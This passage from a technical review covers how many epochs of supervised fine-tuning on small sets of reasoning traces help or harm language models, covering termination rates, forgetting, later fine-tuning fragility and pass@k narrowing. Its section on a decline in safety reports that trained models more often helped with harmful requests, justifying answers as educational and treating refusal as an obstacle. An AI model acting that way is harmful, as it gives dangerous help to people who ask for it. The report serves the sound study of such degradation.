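Other work also uses memorization to decide how long to train. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) proposes choosing the number of epochs and the timing of each repetition based on the model's benchmark scores and how well it retains its reduced loss on earlier data. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that earlier SFT checkpoints can be better starting points for reinforcement learning. They also cite a proposal to select these checkpoints by validation loss or by pass@k with a large k.

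### Weak teachers, wrong answers and forgetting

Dolci's traces might have been unusually suited to repetition, so Kopiczko and colleagues also generated their own with two teacher models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B. Models trained on Qwen3-8B's traces scored higher overall. With either teacher, many epochs on a small set did better than one epoch on a large set. This is more surprising for Qwen3-0.6B, which is much smaller than any of the models in the main experiment.

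The team then split the 8B teacher's traces by whether the final answer was right and trained on each set separately. Repetition helped with both sets, even the one with only wrong answers. In the experiments on unfamiliar facts, by contrast, further epochs made the model's answers to other questions less accurate. One difference is that a trace with a wrong answer can still contain many sound steps, such as setting up an equation or checking an intermediate result.

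The two parts also differ in difficulty, because a teacher fails more often on hard problems. Comparing a model trained on right answers with one trained on wrong answers therefore mixes the effect of the errors with the effect of difficulty. Comparing few and many epochs within each part avoids this.

Published recipes differ on whether to keep wrong answers. Ye and colleagues filtered LIMO's candidate solutions by whether the answer was correct. Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately left mistakes in the s1 traces to capture the process of reasoning, and an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the traces correct. Yu and colleagues also cite a study in which training on incorrect chains of thought improved performance on tasks unlike the training data. So a developer with a few hundred traces needn't assume that wrong ones do more damage with every pass.

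Kopiczko and colleagues also checked whether repetition could make a model forget other things, by testing Olmo3-7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. They compared many epochs on 200 traces with one epoch on larger sets, matching the number of updates. Both lowered the MMLU score, but repeating the 200 traces lowered it less. A plausible reason is that memorized text produces only small gradients, so later passes change the model's weights less than fresh traces would.

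But MMLU measures only one kind of forgetting. The test compares the probabilities the model gives the answer choices after five worked examples, so the model doesn't have to write a response or follow a detailed instruction. In Baseten's support task, long fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's IFEval accuracy by more than half, and a loss of that kind could easily fail to show up in MMLU scores. Kopiczko and colleagues also started from base models, which have no instruction tuning to lose. Their result is reassuring about general knowledge, but it doesn't show that 128 epochs would be as safe for a finished assistant.

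### How much of the gain comes from finishing the response

A reasoning model stops writing when it either produces an end-of-response token or reaches a length limit. If it reaches the limit first, it has usually given no final answer, and the response counts as wrong. In experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues, models trained for one epoch finished 24% of their responses, while models trained for 32 epochs finished about 89%.

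A model that finishes 24% of its responses can't score above 24%, however well it reasons. If these rates apply to the Olmo3-7B averages, at least 14.8 of the 21.6 points gained between one and 32 epochs required the model to finish more of its responses. Kopiczko and colleagues call the relationship causal for this reason. They also break down the results for Olmo3-7B on GPQA, with four responses to each of the 198 questions.

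| Epochs | Distinct traces | Finished | Correct, out of all responses | Correct, out of finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

Overall accuracy tripled, while accuracy among finished responses barely changed and was lowest at 16 epochs. Taken at face value, the last column suggests that repetition taught the model to finish its responses but did not improve its reasoning.

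The last column is only suggestive, though, because easier problems tend to finish first. The one-epoch model's 43.0% probably comes from relatively easy questions, whereas the 16-epoch model's 40.6% covers nearly all of them. A model that keeps almost the same accuracy on a harder mixture may well be reasoning better. The counts between 4 and 16 epochs fit this reading. The model finished 293 more responses, but only 94 more were correct, or 32% of the increase, which isn't far above the 25% expected from guessing among four choices.

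By a rough estimate, finishing more responses could account for between three fifths and all of the 16-epoch model's gain over the one-epoch model on GPQA. If every unfinished response had ended in a random choice among the four answers, the one-epoch model would have scored about 31% and the 16-epoch model about 40%, so the gap would have shrunk from 27 points to 10. If the one-epoch model's unfinished responses had instead been right as often as its finished ones, it would have scored 43%, more than the 16-epoch model.

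The same estimate doesn't work for AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and a guess is almost never right. Dividing Olmo3-7B's average scores by the termination rates gives about 72% for one epoch and 44% for 32. The gap is probably there because the one-epoch model finished mainly the problems it found easy, rather than because repetition made the model's reasoning so much worse.

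A more direct test would make the model answer whenever it reaches its length limit. Muennighoff and colleagues do this with budget forcing, which inserts the marker that ends the thinking stage. It raised s1's GPQA score only from 56.6% to 57.6%, but s1 probably had few unfinished responses that it could help. Applying it to the one-epoch Olmo3-7B would show how many of the missing answers the model could already have given. Ye and colleagues handled the problem during grading, by extracting the most likely final answer from long LIMO responses that ended in repetition. A model that often fails to stop can still earn credit under that rule, so scores from different papers may partly reflect how each team treated unfinished responses.

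It is less clear why one epoch teaches a model so little about stopping. Training on traces with missing endings can cause the problem. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a version of s1 with a limit of 4,096 tokens per example, which cut off 74% of the traces before they ended. The resulting model used an average of 20,721 thinking tokens on AIME problems, compared with 6,984 for the model trained on complete traces, and scored 30% instead of 50%.

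But a lack of training on endings can't easily explain the result at a fixed budget. With a batch size of one, each update trains on one trace, so the one-epoch and 128-epoch runs train on about the same number of endings unless a length limit cuts them off. The one-epoch model may instead get stuck before it reaches a point where stopping would make sense. Li and colleagues saw models with too little SFT repeat intermediate claims and keep reasoning without making progress. If the one-epoch model does the same, its failure to finish is partly a symptom of poor reasoning, and the two explanations for the gain overlap.

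Token accuracy is a poor measure of this problem. An average s1 trace has about 4,700 tokens, and only one ends the response. A model could get every ending wrong and still have a token accuracy above 99.9%. Li and colleagues therefore tracked the share of validation responses that reached the length limit, and took a rate below 5% as a sign that the model had largely adapted to the new style.

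## Why repetition helps reasoning training, and where it stops helping

Kopiczko and colleagues showed that repeating a small set of traces works, but they found no definitive reason for it. The one-epoch runs made just as many updates, so a need for more training on long traces can't explain the result on its own.

### What happens during eight epochs

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models throughout training. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and other base models for eight epochs on 20,480 mathematics problems, each with one correct reasoning trace from Qwen3-32B. The batch size was 256, which gave 80 updates per epoch. The tests covered mathematics and areas missing from the training data, such as code, science and instruction following.

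After one epoch, mathematics scores had improved substantially, but code and science scores had gained little and instruction following was worse than in the base model. Earlier researchers had seen this pattern and concluded that SFT on mathematics doesn't transfer to other subjects. Over eight epochs, however, many scores dipped early and then recovered. Qwen3-14B-Base rose from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA and from 64.2% to 68.9% on IFEval. Training on traces from a different teacher, DeepSeek-R1, or on a dataset of code problems gave similar results. But InternLM2.5-20B, a model from another family, finished below its starting score on IFEval.

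Response length rose sharply early in training and then fell, and the longest responses tended to come with the lowest scores. Early checkpoints kept pursuing unproductive approaches. Later checkpoints were more accurate and wrote shorter responses, and their correct answers contained more self-checking. The models seem to learn to write at length before they learn which lines of reasoning are worth continuing.

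A developer can use response length as a rough progress check, since measuring it requires no reference answers. If responses are still getting shorter, training probably hasn't finished.

The dip also appeared in runs with a constant learning rate, so the decay schedule didn't cause it. But the eight-epoch run made eight times as many updates as the one-epoch run. Ren and colleagues cite a 2025 study, *Through the Valley*, in which training on a small amount of long-trace data lengthened responses and lowered mathematics scores, and adding more data restored the scores. Recovery may therefore depend on the total amount of training, whether the traces are fresh or repeated.

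### Repeated and fresh traces over 640 updates

To separate repetition from the number of updates, Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base in three ways, each with 640 updates.

| Distinct traces | Epochs | Batch size | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench (code) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7% | 59.9% | 51.7% | 63.4% |
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0% | 46.8% | 45.4% | 59.8% |
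| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |

The first two runs are directly comparable because they used the same batch size and processed the same number of examples. The run that repeated 2,500 traces scored 13.7 points higher on AIME and 13.1 points higher on GPQA than the run with fresh traces. The AIME gap is about four of the 30 problems, but the gap is nearly as large on GPQA, which has 198 questions. Fresh traces did better on one benchmark, a hallucination test, by 2.6 points.

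The third run did best on all four benchmarks in the table, and Ren and colleagues conclude that diversity still adds value. This is plausible, but the run also processed eight times as many examples as the other two, because its batches were eight times as large. Training on the 2,500 traces for 64 epochs with a batch size of 256 would also take 640 updates, and would show how much of the extra 4.3 points on AIME came from the larger batch.

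Underfitting only partly explains these results. One pass does leave long traces poorly learned, but in the first two runs the model learned more from repeated traces even with the same amount of training.

### Drawing out abilities the model already has

Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition may bring out abilities the model learned in pretraining rather than teach new ones. There is good evidence that training on reasoning traces works this way in general.

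Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, selected problems that a base model already answered correctly in at least seven of eight attempts. This left 444 problems for Qwen3-8B-Base and 643 for Qwen3-14B-Base. They sampled many solutions to each problem from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and trained the base models on them. This improved scores on mathematics benchmarks about as much as training on 3,000 randomly chosen problems did. The models could already solve the easy problems, so they can't have improved mainly by learning new answers.

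The same team trained Qwen3-4B-Base only on traces with wrong final answers and tested it on problems from its training set. Accuracy rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, nearly as high as the 36.4% from training on correct traces. If the model had been memorizing the wrong answers, accuracy should have fallen. This result came after three epochs, though, and a model that has fully memorized its traces could behave differently.

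Ren and colleagues found transfer from an even narrower source. They trained on traces from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen3-14B-Base went from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME 2024, although the game involves very little mathematical knowledge. The procedure of trying something, checking it and backing up probably carried over. InternLM2.5-20B, which started out much weaker at reasoning, only went from 1.7% to 2.3%. Such a procedure seems to help only a model that already has enough knowledge to use it.

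Neither team varied the number of epochs in these experiments. If every trace demonstrates the same habits, a few hundred traces may be enough, which would explain why repeating them loses little. But fresh traces demonstrate those habits too, so elicitation doesn't explain why repetition does better than fresh data.

### Staying on track for thousands of tokens

In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on sets of 36,000 to 2.2 million mathematics and code traces. With every mixture, scores rose from the first epoch to the fifth and levelled off between the fifth and sixth. They attribute the benefit of this mild overfitting to exposure bias, a reason specific to long responses. The model is trained to predict each token after a correct passage from the demonstration, but during generation it has to continue from its own text, including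 any mistakes.

This matters more for long responses, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the model has a 1-in-1,000 chance at each token of making an error it can't recover from.

| Risk per token | Chance of no fatal slip in 200 tokens | Chance of no fatal slip in 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 37% |

Reasoning models catch many of their own mistakes, so the danger is smaller than these figures suggest. Still, a tenfold drop in risk barely affects the short response but determines whether the long one is usable.

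Repetition could lower the risk by making the model more certain of its next token, so that it samples fewer odd continuations. Kopiczko and colleagues did find that entropy fell with more epochs. This could explain an advantage over fresh data if training on repeated traces makes the model more certain than the same number of updates on fresh ones.

Repetition may help by making the model more certain, but this is still a hypothesis. One test would be to sample from a one-epoch model at a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely without further training. If that closed much of the gap with a model trained for more epochs, greater certainty would be a large part of the cause. If the model still wandered or repeated itself, repetition must have taught the other model something else.

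### Repetition in small models trained from scratch

Repetition can also help models that have no pretraining and write no reasoning. In *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained small transformers (at most 35 million parameters) on three mathematical tasks. They generated the examples with a program, so they could compare repeated examples with an effectively unlimited supply of new ones.

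Charton and Kempe trained models to find the greatest common divisor of two integers, and counted how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 the models predicted correctly. After about a billion training examples, models trained only on fresh examples got 27 right, while models trained on 25 million examples, each seen about 42 times, got 62.

In multiplication modulo 67 (the remainder after dividing the product by 67), the results depended even more on dataset size. Every model trained on 600 million examples in total.

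| Distinct examples | Average passes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% |
| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% |
| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 3.0% |

The averages combine runs with very different results. With 50 million examples, seven of 25 models learned the task almost perfectly, while others stopped improving partway. None of the 30 models with unlimited data learned it.

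The team also mixed repeated and fresh examples. In the greatest-common-divisor task, they showed the model a random 50,000 examples about 3,000 times each while training it normally on the rest of a 100-million-example set. This raised the score from 37 to 69. Choosing the repeated examples more carefully gave no further benefit.

These models had no earlier abilities for repetition to bring out, and their answers were too short for errors to build up over thousands of tokens. Some of the benefit of repetition must therefore come from something else, perhaps because models learn a pattern more easily from examples they have already partly learned. But the experiments started from random weights and used tens of millions of examples, so they can't show that the same thing happens when a pretrained model is trained on 400 traces.

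No single explanation covers all the results. For long traces, I would put most weight on a combination of elicitation and greater certainty, in which a few traces contain the habits the model needs and repetition makes it follow them reliably.

### Learning rate, model strength and data quality

Ren and colleagues tried to make Qwen3-14B-Base overfit by training it for 16 epochs. With the usual learning rate of 5e-5 and a gradual decay, scores on most benchmarks held steady or kept improving. When the rate stayed constant at 5e-5, some scores outside mathematics declined late in the run. At a constant 1e-4, scores fell broadly, including in mathematics, and responses grew longer again.

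The learning rate therefore determined whether sixteen passes over the same traces damaged the model. Some of the damage in the last run may not be due to overfitting, since large updates can also harm a model that trains on fresh data. A run with the same learning rate and 1,280 updates on unrepeated traces would help separate these two causes. The return of long responses is a useful warning sign whatever the cause.

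More passes also can't make up for a weak model. On the same data and schedule, Qwen3-14B-Base improved broadly, the 8B and 4B models improved less, and the 1.7B model gained little or got worse on every benchmark. The small models' responses stayed long. Ren and colleagues think such models imitate the style of careful reasoning without learning to use it.

Repetition also stops helping when the solutions are poor. For the same 20,000 problems, the team replaced the traces with short solutions written by people, many with missing steps. After eight epochs, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 14.0% on AIME 2024, slightly below its 14.7% before training, and its score on code fell from 37.5% to 20.4%. Scores recovered little or not at all after the early dip. With short model-written solutions to the same problems, the scores were 17.0% on AIME 2024 and 40.3% on code, so brevity alone didn't cause the decline.

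A weak teacher also limits the gains from repetition. When Kopiczko and colleagues trained on traces from Qwen3-0.6B, quadrupling the update budget didn't raise the best score.

### Compressed reasoning

Long reasoning traces take a lot of compute to generate, so developers sometimes train on shortened ones. In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tested whether repetition works equally well for different kinds of shortening. They used chains of additions, subtractions and multiplications modulo 23.

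Suppose the problem is to add 5 to 2 and then multiply by 3. An explicit trace contains both steps, 2 + 5 = 7 and 7 × 3 = 21. A composed trace combines them as (2 + 5) × 3 = 21, which shows both operations but leaves out the 7. An implicit trace contains only the last step of each group, so the addition never appears and the model has to do it internally.

The team trained two models of about three billion parameters on chains of 8, 16 or 24 operations and tested them on chains of 32 to 104. They compared training on 6,000 examples for one epoch, on the same 6,000 for 64 epochs, and on 384,000 examples for one epoch. The last two setups had the same training budget.

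With composed traces, 64 epochs on the small set did better than one, but with implicit traces they did worse. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that implicit traces encourage memorization or tie the model to the chain lengths it trained on. This makes sense, because a composed trace shows how to get each result, while an implicit trace leaves the model to infer part of the rule. With only 6,000 examples, memorizing the results may be easier than inferring the rule.

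Even for composed traces, 384,000 fresh examples did better than 64 passes over 6,000, so repetition doesn't beat fresh data for every kind of written reasoning. However, the exercises were synthetic and covered one narrow skill, and the models had to handle chains much longer than any in training, which may favor variety.

### A decline in safety

Training on long traces also made the models in Ren and colleagues' experiments more likely to help with harmful requests. The team tested three base models on 300 such requests and used GPT-4.1 to judge the responses. The share of requests the models helped with rose substantially in all three after training on the mathematics traces. It rose much less when the team trained them on the same problems and final solutions without the thinking in between.

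Before training, the models often refused directly. Afterwards, they tended to start with a warning, justify answering as supposedly educational, and then provide the harmful details. A simple text-matching detector found this rationalization in 6.3% of responses from the base model, 31.0% after training without the thinking, and 67.3% after training with it. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models learned to work around obstacles and came to treat refusal as another one.

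They attribute the decline to the reasoning traces. Training ran for the same number of epochs on both versions of the dataset, so epoch count can't explain the difference in results. The team didn't compare repeated with fresh traces on safety, so repetition could still make the decline worse. The full traces also contain far more text, so each epoch can change the model more. A developer who adds epochs to improve mathematics scores should therefore retest refusals after training.

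### Batch size changes what an epoch does

One epoch was 80 updates in the main experiment by Ren and colleagues and 51,200 in the largest run by Kopiczko and colleagues. A poor result may mean that the model has made too few updates, if it trained for one epoch at a large batch size, or too many, if it trained for several epochs at a small one.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Loop the Loopies!* that large batches make repetition safer. They trained a six-billion-parameter model on demonstrations for about ten epochs, with at least 1,024 sequences per batch. Scores on reasoning and general knowledge kept rising, and they saw no overfitting, which they say often begins between the second and fourth epochs in conventional SFT. They suspect that averaging over so many sequences prevents each update from specializing on a few examples.

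Dataset size may matter more than batch size. The ten epochs covered two trillion tokens, or roughly 200 billion per pass, which is very large for SFT. At 128 million token positions per batch, the run made more than 15,000 updates, so the model had many chances to memorize the data. Yet training and evaluation loss stayed almost identical, as one would expect if the dataset was too large to memorize. Testing the batch size explanation would require training on one dataset of ordinary size with several batch sizes, tuning the learning rate for each.

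### Why another study found two epochs enough

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* recommends fresh examples and about two epochs. This seems to contradict the results on reasoning traces, though the experiments differ in several ways.

| | Baseten's customer tasks | Long reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Fixed business tasks with long prompts | Reasoning problems, tested mainly on mathematics and science |
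| Starting model | Probably instruction-tuned already | Base models |
| Response length | 167 to 3,019 tokens on average with Qwen3 | Up to 10,000 or 16,384 tokens |
| Main evidence on fresh data | Validation loss | Share of problems solved |

Much of the conflict comes from how the effect of repetition is measured. In both sets of experiments, validation loss could rise with repetition while the quality of the responses stayed the same or improved.

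Extra passes improved responses by about 20 points on reasoning benchmarks, but little or not at all on the customer tasks. Response length is one likely reason, since a model that writes 167 tokens has far fewer chances to make a mistake or reach the length limit. It can't be the only reason, because responses in Baseten's docs task averaged about 3,000 tokens and validation loss still reached its minimum at about two epochs.

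The amount left to learn also matters. *Don't Repeat Yourself* measured solved programming problems, so validation loss can't explain why its results favor short training. On HumanEval+, it reports pass@100 of 95.7% after one epoch, 96.3% after two and 95.5% after three. A model that already solves nearly everything in 100 attempts has little to gain from more epochs.

Differences between the starting models probably explain the opposite results on instruction following. Before fine-tuning, Baseten's 8B model scored 0.78 on IFEval, counting a prompt as correct only if the response met every requirement. Ren and colleagues' Qwen3-8B-Base scored 54.8% on an easier count that gives credit for each requirement separately. Baseten's model had almost certainly already been trained to follow instructions, and long fine-tuning eroded that ability. A base model has much less of it to lose and can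 gain some from the traces.

The right number of epochs therefore depends on the task. Two is a sensible starting point for adapting a finished assistant to a narrow task with short answers, but probably too few for teaching a capable base model to write long reasoning from a small dataset.

### New solutions to the same problems

A developer who has run out of problems can also sample several solutions to each one from a teacher model. The model being trained then sees the same problem repeatedly but imitates a different solution each time. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) report in *OpenThoughts* that this can enlarge a source of questions at least 16-fold and that the larger datasets improve performance significantly. They also tried many ways of filtering out bad answers, and none helped much, so developers can keep most of the teacher's solutions and need to generate fewer.

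New problems may still be more useful. Liu and colleagues increased both the number of problems and the number of solutions per problem. Both changes helped, but adding problems helped more.

Yu and colleagues, in their work on easy problems and wrong answers, also held the number of sampled solutions fixed. They compared 500 problems with 128 solutions each against 16,000 problems with four each, training only on the correct solutions. Average mathematics scores were almost identical.

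The two results are compatible if a few hundred problems are enough to teach the habits of reasoning and broader coverage helps in larger datasets. Liu and colleagues used up to 2.2 million traces, including code, whereas Yu and colleagues sampled 64,000 solutions, all to mathematics problems.

Neither comparison shows whether 128 different solutions are better than 128 passes over one solution. New solutions make the model less likely to memorize particular wording, but they may also lower its confidence in each token, which could matter for long responses. Generating them also takes teacher compute, while another epoch takes only training compute. Liu and colleagues combined the two methods by training for several epochs on datasets with several solutions per problem.

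Benchmark scores right after training may not be enough to decide whether to repeat solutions, because *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports that repeated solutions make a reasoning adapter fragile under later fine-tuning.

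## What repeated training texts cost after training ends

Most of the experiments so far scored models as soon as SFT ended, by the average quality of a single response. That is a good guide for someone who will use the model unchanged and sample one answer per question. But developers often train a reasoning model again, with reinforcement learning or on other kinds of data. Users may sample dozens of answers to a hard problem and keep one that passes a check. Someone may also try to make the model recite its training data, which can include private emails or customer records. Repetition can do harm in each of these cases while the score at the end of SFT stays the same or improves. (Weaker instruction following and more frequent help with harmful requests are easier to catch, because tests run straight after SFT reveal them.)

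### Equal scores until the next stage of training

Ely Sheikh tested the effect of further training in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, published in September 2026. The starting model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, already solved 94.7% of the 221 test problems when it reasoned before answering. Sheikh trained LoRA adapters on the model's own correct solutions to other problems, so the training taught no new mathematics. Every run had 140 updates with 32 solutions each, and the runs differed only in how much they repeated solutions.

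After SFT, each adapter went through one more epoch of training on 8,544 everyday instructions with human-written answers, at the same learning rate.

| Model | Problems | Distinct solutions | Passes over each solution | Score after SFT | Score after the extra epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 579 | 579 | 7.7 | 95.4% | 86.0% |
| Once-trained | 4,480 | 4,480 | 1 | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Fresh-solution | 579 | About 4,470 | 1 | 94.6% | 95.0% |

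For these scores, Sheikh started each response with the marker that opens the model's reasoning block. The scores therefore measure how well a model reasons when it has to, but not how often it would reason unprompted.

The drilled model trained on repeated texts, but also on far fewer problems than the once-trained model, and either could have caused the drop. The fresh-solution model trained on the drilled model's 579 problems, in the same order and equally often, but with a different correct solution nearly every time. It showed no drop, so the cause was repeating the same text rather than the shortage of problems.

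Harsher training widened the gap. After twenty updates on the same kind of instructions at three times the learning rate, the drilled model scored 59.3%. After twenty updates at that rate on puzzles whose answers contained no reasoning, it scored 22.5%. The other two models stayed above 94% in both tests.

The 9B model's losses also grew with the number of passes. After about three passes, it lost at most 2.4 points in either of the harsher tests. After five, the number s1 used, it lost 9.5 points in the instruction test, and after 7.7 it lost 36. But some other models lost much more after about three passes. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 16.6 points in the puzzle test, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano lost 25.8 in the instruction test, although some of Nemotron's loss also occurred without drilling.

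The direction of the effect is well supported, since it recurred in two further runs with new problems, with traces from a stronger model and on an arithmetic game. Its size is much less certain. In the harsher instruction test, the 9B model trained on repeated texts lost between 12.6 and 61.1 points more than the one trained on each text once, depending on the run and the set of problems. None of Sheikh's measurements at the end of SFT predicted which sets would do worst.

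### Larger factors and larger updates

To each weight matrix it modifies, a LoRA adapter adds the product of two small matrices, U and V. When an update changes them by ΔU and ΔV, the product changes by approximately

$$U\,\Delta V + \Delta U\,V$$

The effect of changing one factor therefore depends on the current size of the other. If the factors were single numbers instead of matrices, adding 0.1 to both would change their product by 0.21 if both started at 1, and by 0.41 if both started at 2. Adam, the optimizer used here, takes steps of similar size for every parameter, so an adapter with larger factors changes the model's weights more at the same learning rate.

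Drilling enlarged the factors. The drilled adapter's U matrices had a combined norm (a measure of overall size) of 27.8, compared with 14.2 for the once-trained adapter. Five updates of the harsher instruction training then moved the drilled weights 2.4 times as far as the once-trained ones. Sheikh suggests, as a guess, that repeated texts produce the same gradients on every pass, and that these add up instead of partly cancelling.

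The size of the updates alone doesn't explain several results. At the normal learning rate, the drilled model's extra loss stayed at about 10 to 13 points from twenty updates to a full epoch, even though its weights kept moving. The models drilled for about eight passes had factors of nearly the same size, but their losses varied fivefold. The once-trained model lost nothing in 60 updates at triple the normal learning rate, although its weights probably moved at least as far as the drilled model's had when that model had already lost 12 points.

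So the drilled weights are probably fragile in themselves, and the larger updates add to the damage. A direct test would be to lower the learning rate for the drilled adapter until its weights move no further than the once-trained model's.

Greater certainty doesn't explain the fragility either. Sheikh trained another model with a single pass over solutions sampled at a low temperature. Its outputs moved three quarters as far from the original model's as the drilled model's did, but it did about as well on the harsher tests as the once-trained model. People who repeat traces to make a model more consistent may therefore be able to get that consistency without the fragility by training once on low-temperature samples.

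### Recovery and prevention

The drilled model could still reason after the later training, but no longer did so reliably. After the puzzle test, 49% of its responses stopped within 100 tokens, before completing most of the working. Appending "Wait" when a response ended too early recovered 41% of the extra loss after the instruction test, but only 6.5% after the puzzle test.

A little more training worked much better. Sheikh took the model that had fallen to 59.3% and trained it on the base model's solutions to new problems. Five updates closed 98% of the gap to the once-trained model. Twenty updates on reasoning about everyday requests, with almost no mathematics, worked equally well. The training that lowered the model's score had therefore suppressed its reasoning rather than erased it.

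Sheikh also tested three ways to prevent the loss. The first merges the drilled adapter into the base weights and starts a new adapter for the next stage. The second, replay, mixes some of the old solutions into the later training, with two examples in every batch of 32. The third uses fresh solutions during SFT, as in the main experiment.

| Later training | No remedy | Merge and start a new adapter | Replay | Fresh solutions |
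|---|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch of instructions | 86.0% | 96.2% | Not tested | 95.0% |
| Instructions at triple the rate | 59.3% | 86.4% | 91.5% | 94.9% |
| Puzzles at triple the rate | 22.5% | 3.5% | 55.8% | 94.2% |

Merging protected the model during ordinary instruction tuning and takes almost no extra work, so it is a sensible precaution for anyone who inherits an adapter trained for many epochs. The 3.5% in the last row is weak evidence about repetition, because the once-trained model also fell to 13.3% when it started that test with a new adapter. In a gentler 60-update stage, replay cut the extra loss from 13.1 points to 1.1.

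Fresh solutions gave the best protection in the harsher tests, but they require up to eight correct solutions per problem. They may also be the wrong choice for a skill the model lacks. Sheikh tested this by teaching the model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7, starting from a score of 0.2%. Repetition mainly made the new procedure harder to learn, with the drilled model reaching 37.9% and the once-trained model 66.3%. The fresh-solution model scored in between, but it had lost the most after 60 updates of instruction tuning. The harsher instruction test wiped out the skill in all three models.

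All the reasoning training in these experiments used LoRA. The s1 and LIMO teams updated every weight, and nobody has tested whether repetition makes fully fine-tuned models fragile in the same way. The main experiments also started from a model near its highest possible score, so they provide little evidence about reasoning gains produced by SFT. Sheikh tried to study such gains in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but training on the traces lowered its accuracy, and the extra epoch of instructions lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 25.3% even in the model that hadn't been trained on the traces.

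### How more attempts can reveal a loss

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt. Its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@k is the average of this quantity over a set of problems. A model can raise its average p and still lower its pass@k. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with two problems. One model always solves the first problem and never the second, so its pass@k is 50% for every k. Another model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, so its pass@1 is only 10%, but its pass@50 is 99.5%.

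Longer SFT can push a model from the second pattern towards the first. With each epoch, the model puts more probability on its most likely answer to each problem. If that answer is right, single attempts succeed more often. If it is wrong, further attempts mostly repeat the mistake, and the model stops producing the correct answers it used to give occasionally.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 12,000 competition problems, training it to give the answer directly without any reasoning.

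| Epoch | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4,000 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

A developer who could check 256 answers per problem would stop after the first epoch, even though pass@1 kept improving with more training. The model became much more confident in its top answers during training, but by the end only a small share of its most confident answers were right.

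The right-hand column probably overstates the loss of mathematical ability. A model that gets 4% of answers right in one try and 82% in thousands of tries must be reaching many correct answers by something close to guessing. The narrowing was also milder when Chen and colleagues trained the model on written solutions. Pass@64 rose from 51.2% after one epoch to 61.7% after three, then slipped to 60.9% after five, while pass@1 rose from 4.3% to 9.0% and then to 9.9%.

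*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model's outputs narrow during training. The researchers trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B, for ten epochs on 30,000 rephrased mathematics problems. Pass@1 kept improving, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. They also sampled 100 solutions from the Gemma model for each test problem in the grade-school benchmark GSM8K. As training went on, the model moved towards a single solution per problem, with fewer different final answers, fewer different sequences of arithmetic steps and more similar wording across the samples.

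They also derived an upper limit on pass@k that separates average accuracy from how unevenly a model succeeds across problems:

$$\text{pass@}k \le 1-\left[(1-\bar p)^2+\operatorname{Var}(p)\right]^{k/2}$$

Here p̄ is the average chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and Var(p) is how much that chance varies between problems. If a model with p̄ = 0.5 has an even chance on every problem, the variance is zero and pass@2 is 75%. If it always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, the variance is 0.25 and pass@2 is 50%. The limit is exact for two attempts. During SFT, average accuracy rose, which raises the limit, but the variance also rose, which lowers it.

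The effect was weaker on long reasoning traces. When Dang, Baek and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on 114,000 traces, its pass@16 and pass@32 on AIME 2024 kept improving, though more slowly towards the end. This may be because long traces leave room for different routes to an answer and because the dataset was large. Neither experiment measured pass@k after dozens of epochs on a few hundred traces, which is where narrowing would matter most for recipes like LIMO.

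### Keeping the alternatives

Dang, Baek and colleagues recover much of the lost variety by averaging the weights of the checkpoint from after the first epoch with those of a later one. The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the later checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. On MATH-500, it did 5–7% better than the last checkpoint when a majority vote or a reward model selected the final answer from many samples. The method requires a saved copy of the early weights but no extra training.

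Sampling at a higher temperature also restores variety, but it makes each attempt less accurate. In the same experiments, it never raised pass@k as much as averaging did.

Chen and colleagues change the loss instead. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct response, ordinary SFT minimizes −ln p. Their loss for a user who plans N attempts is

$$-\ln\left(1-(1-p)^N\right)$$

Once the response's probability p is well above 1/N, N attempts will almost certainly include the response, and training stops raising p. With N = 256, an example at p = 0.1% still gets 88% of its usual gradient, one at 1% gets 21%, and one at 5% gets practically none. Further epochs therefore have little effect on examples the model already handles well enough.

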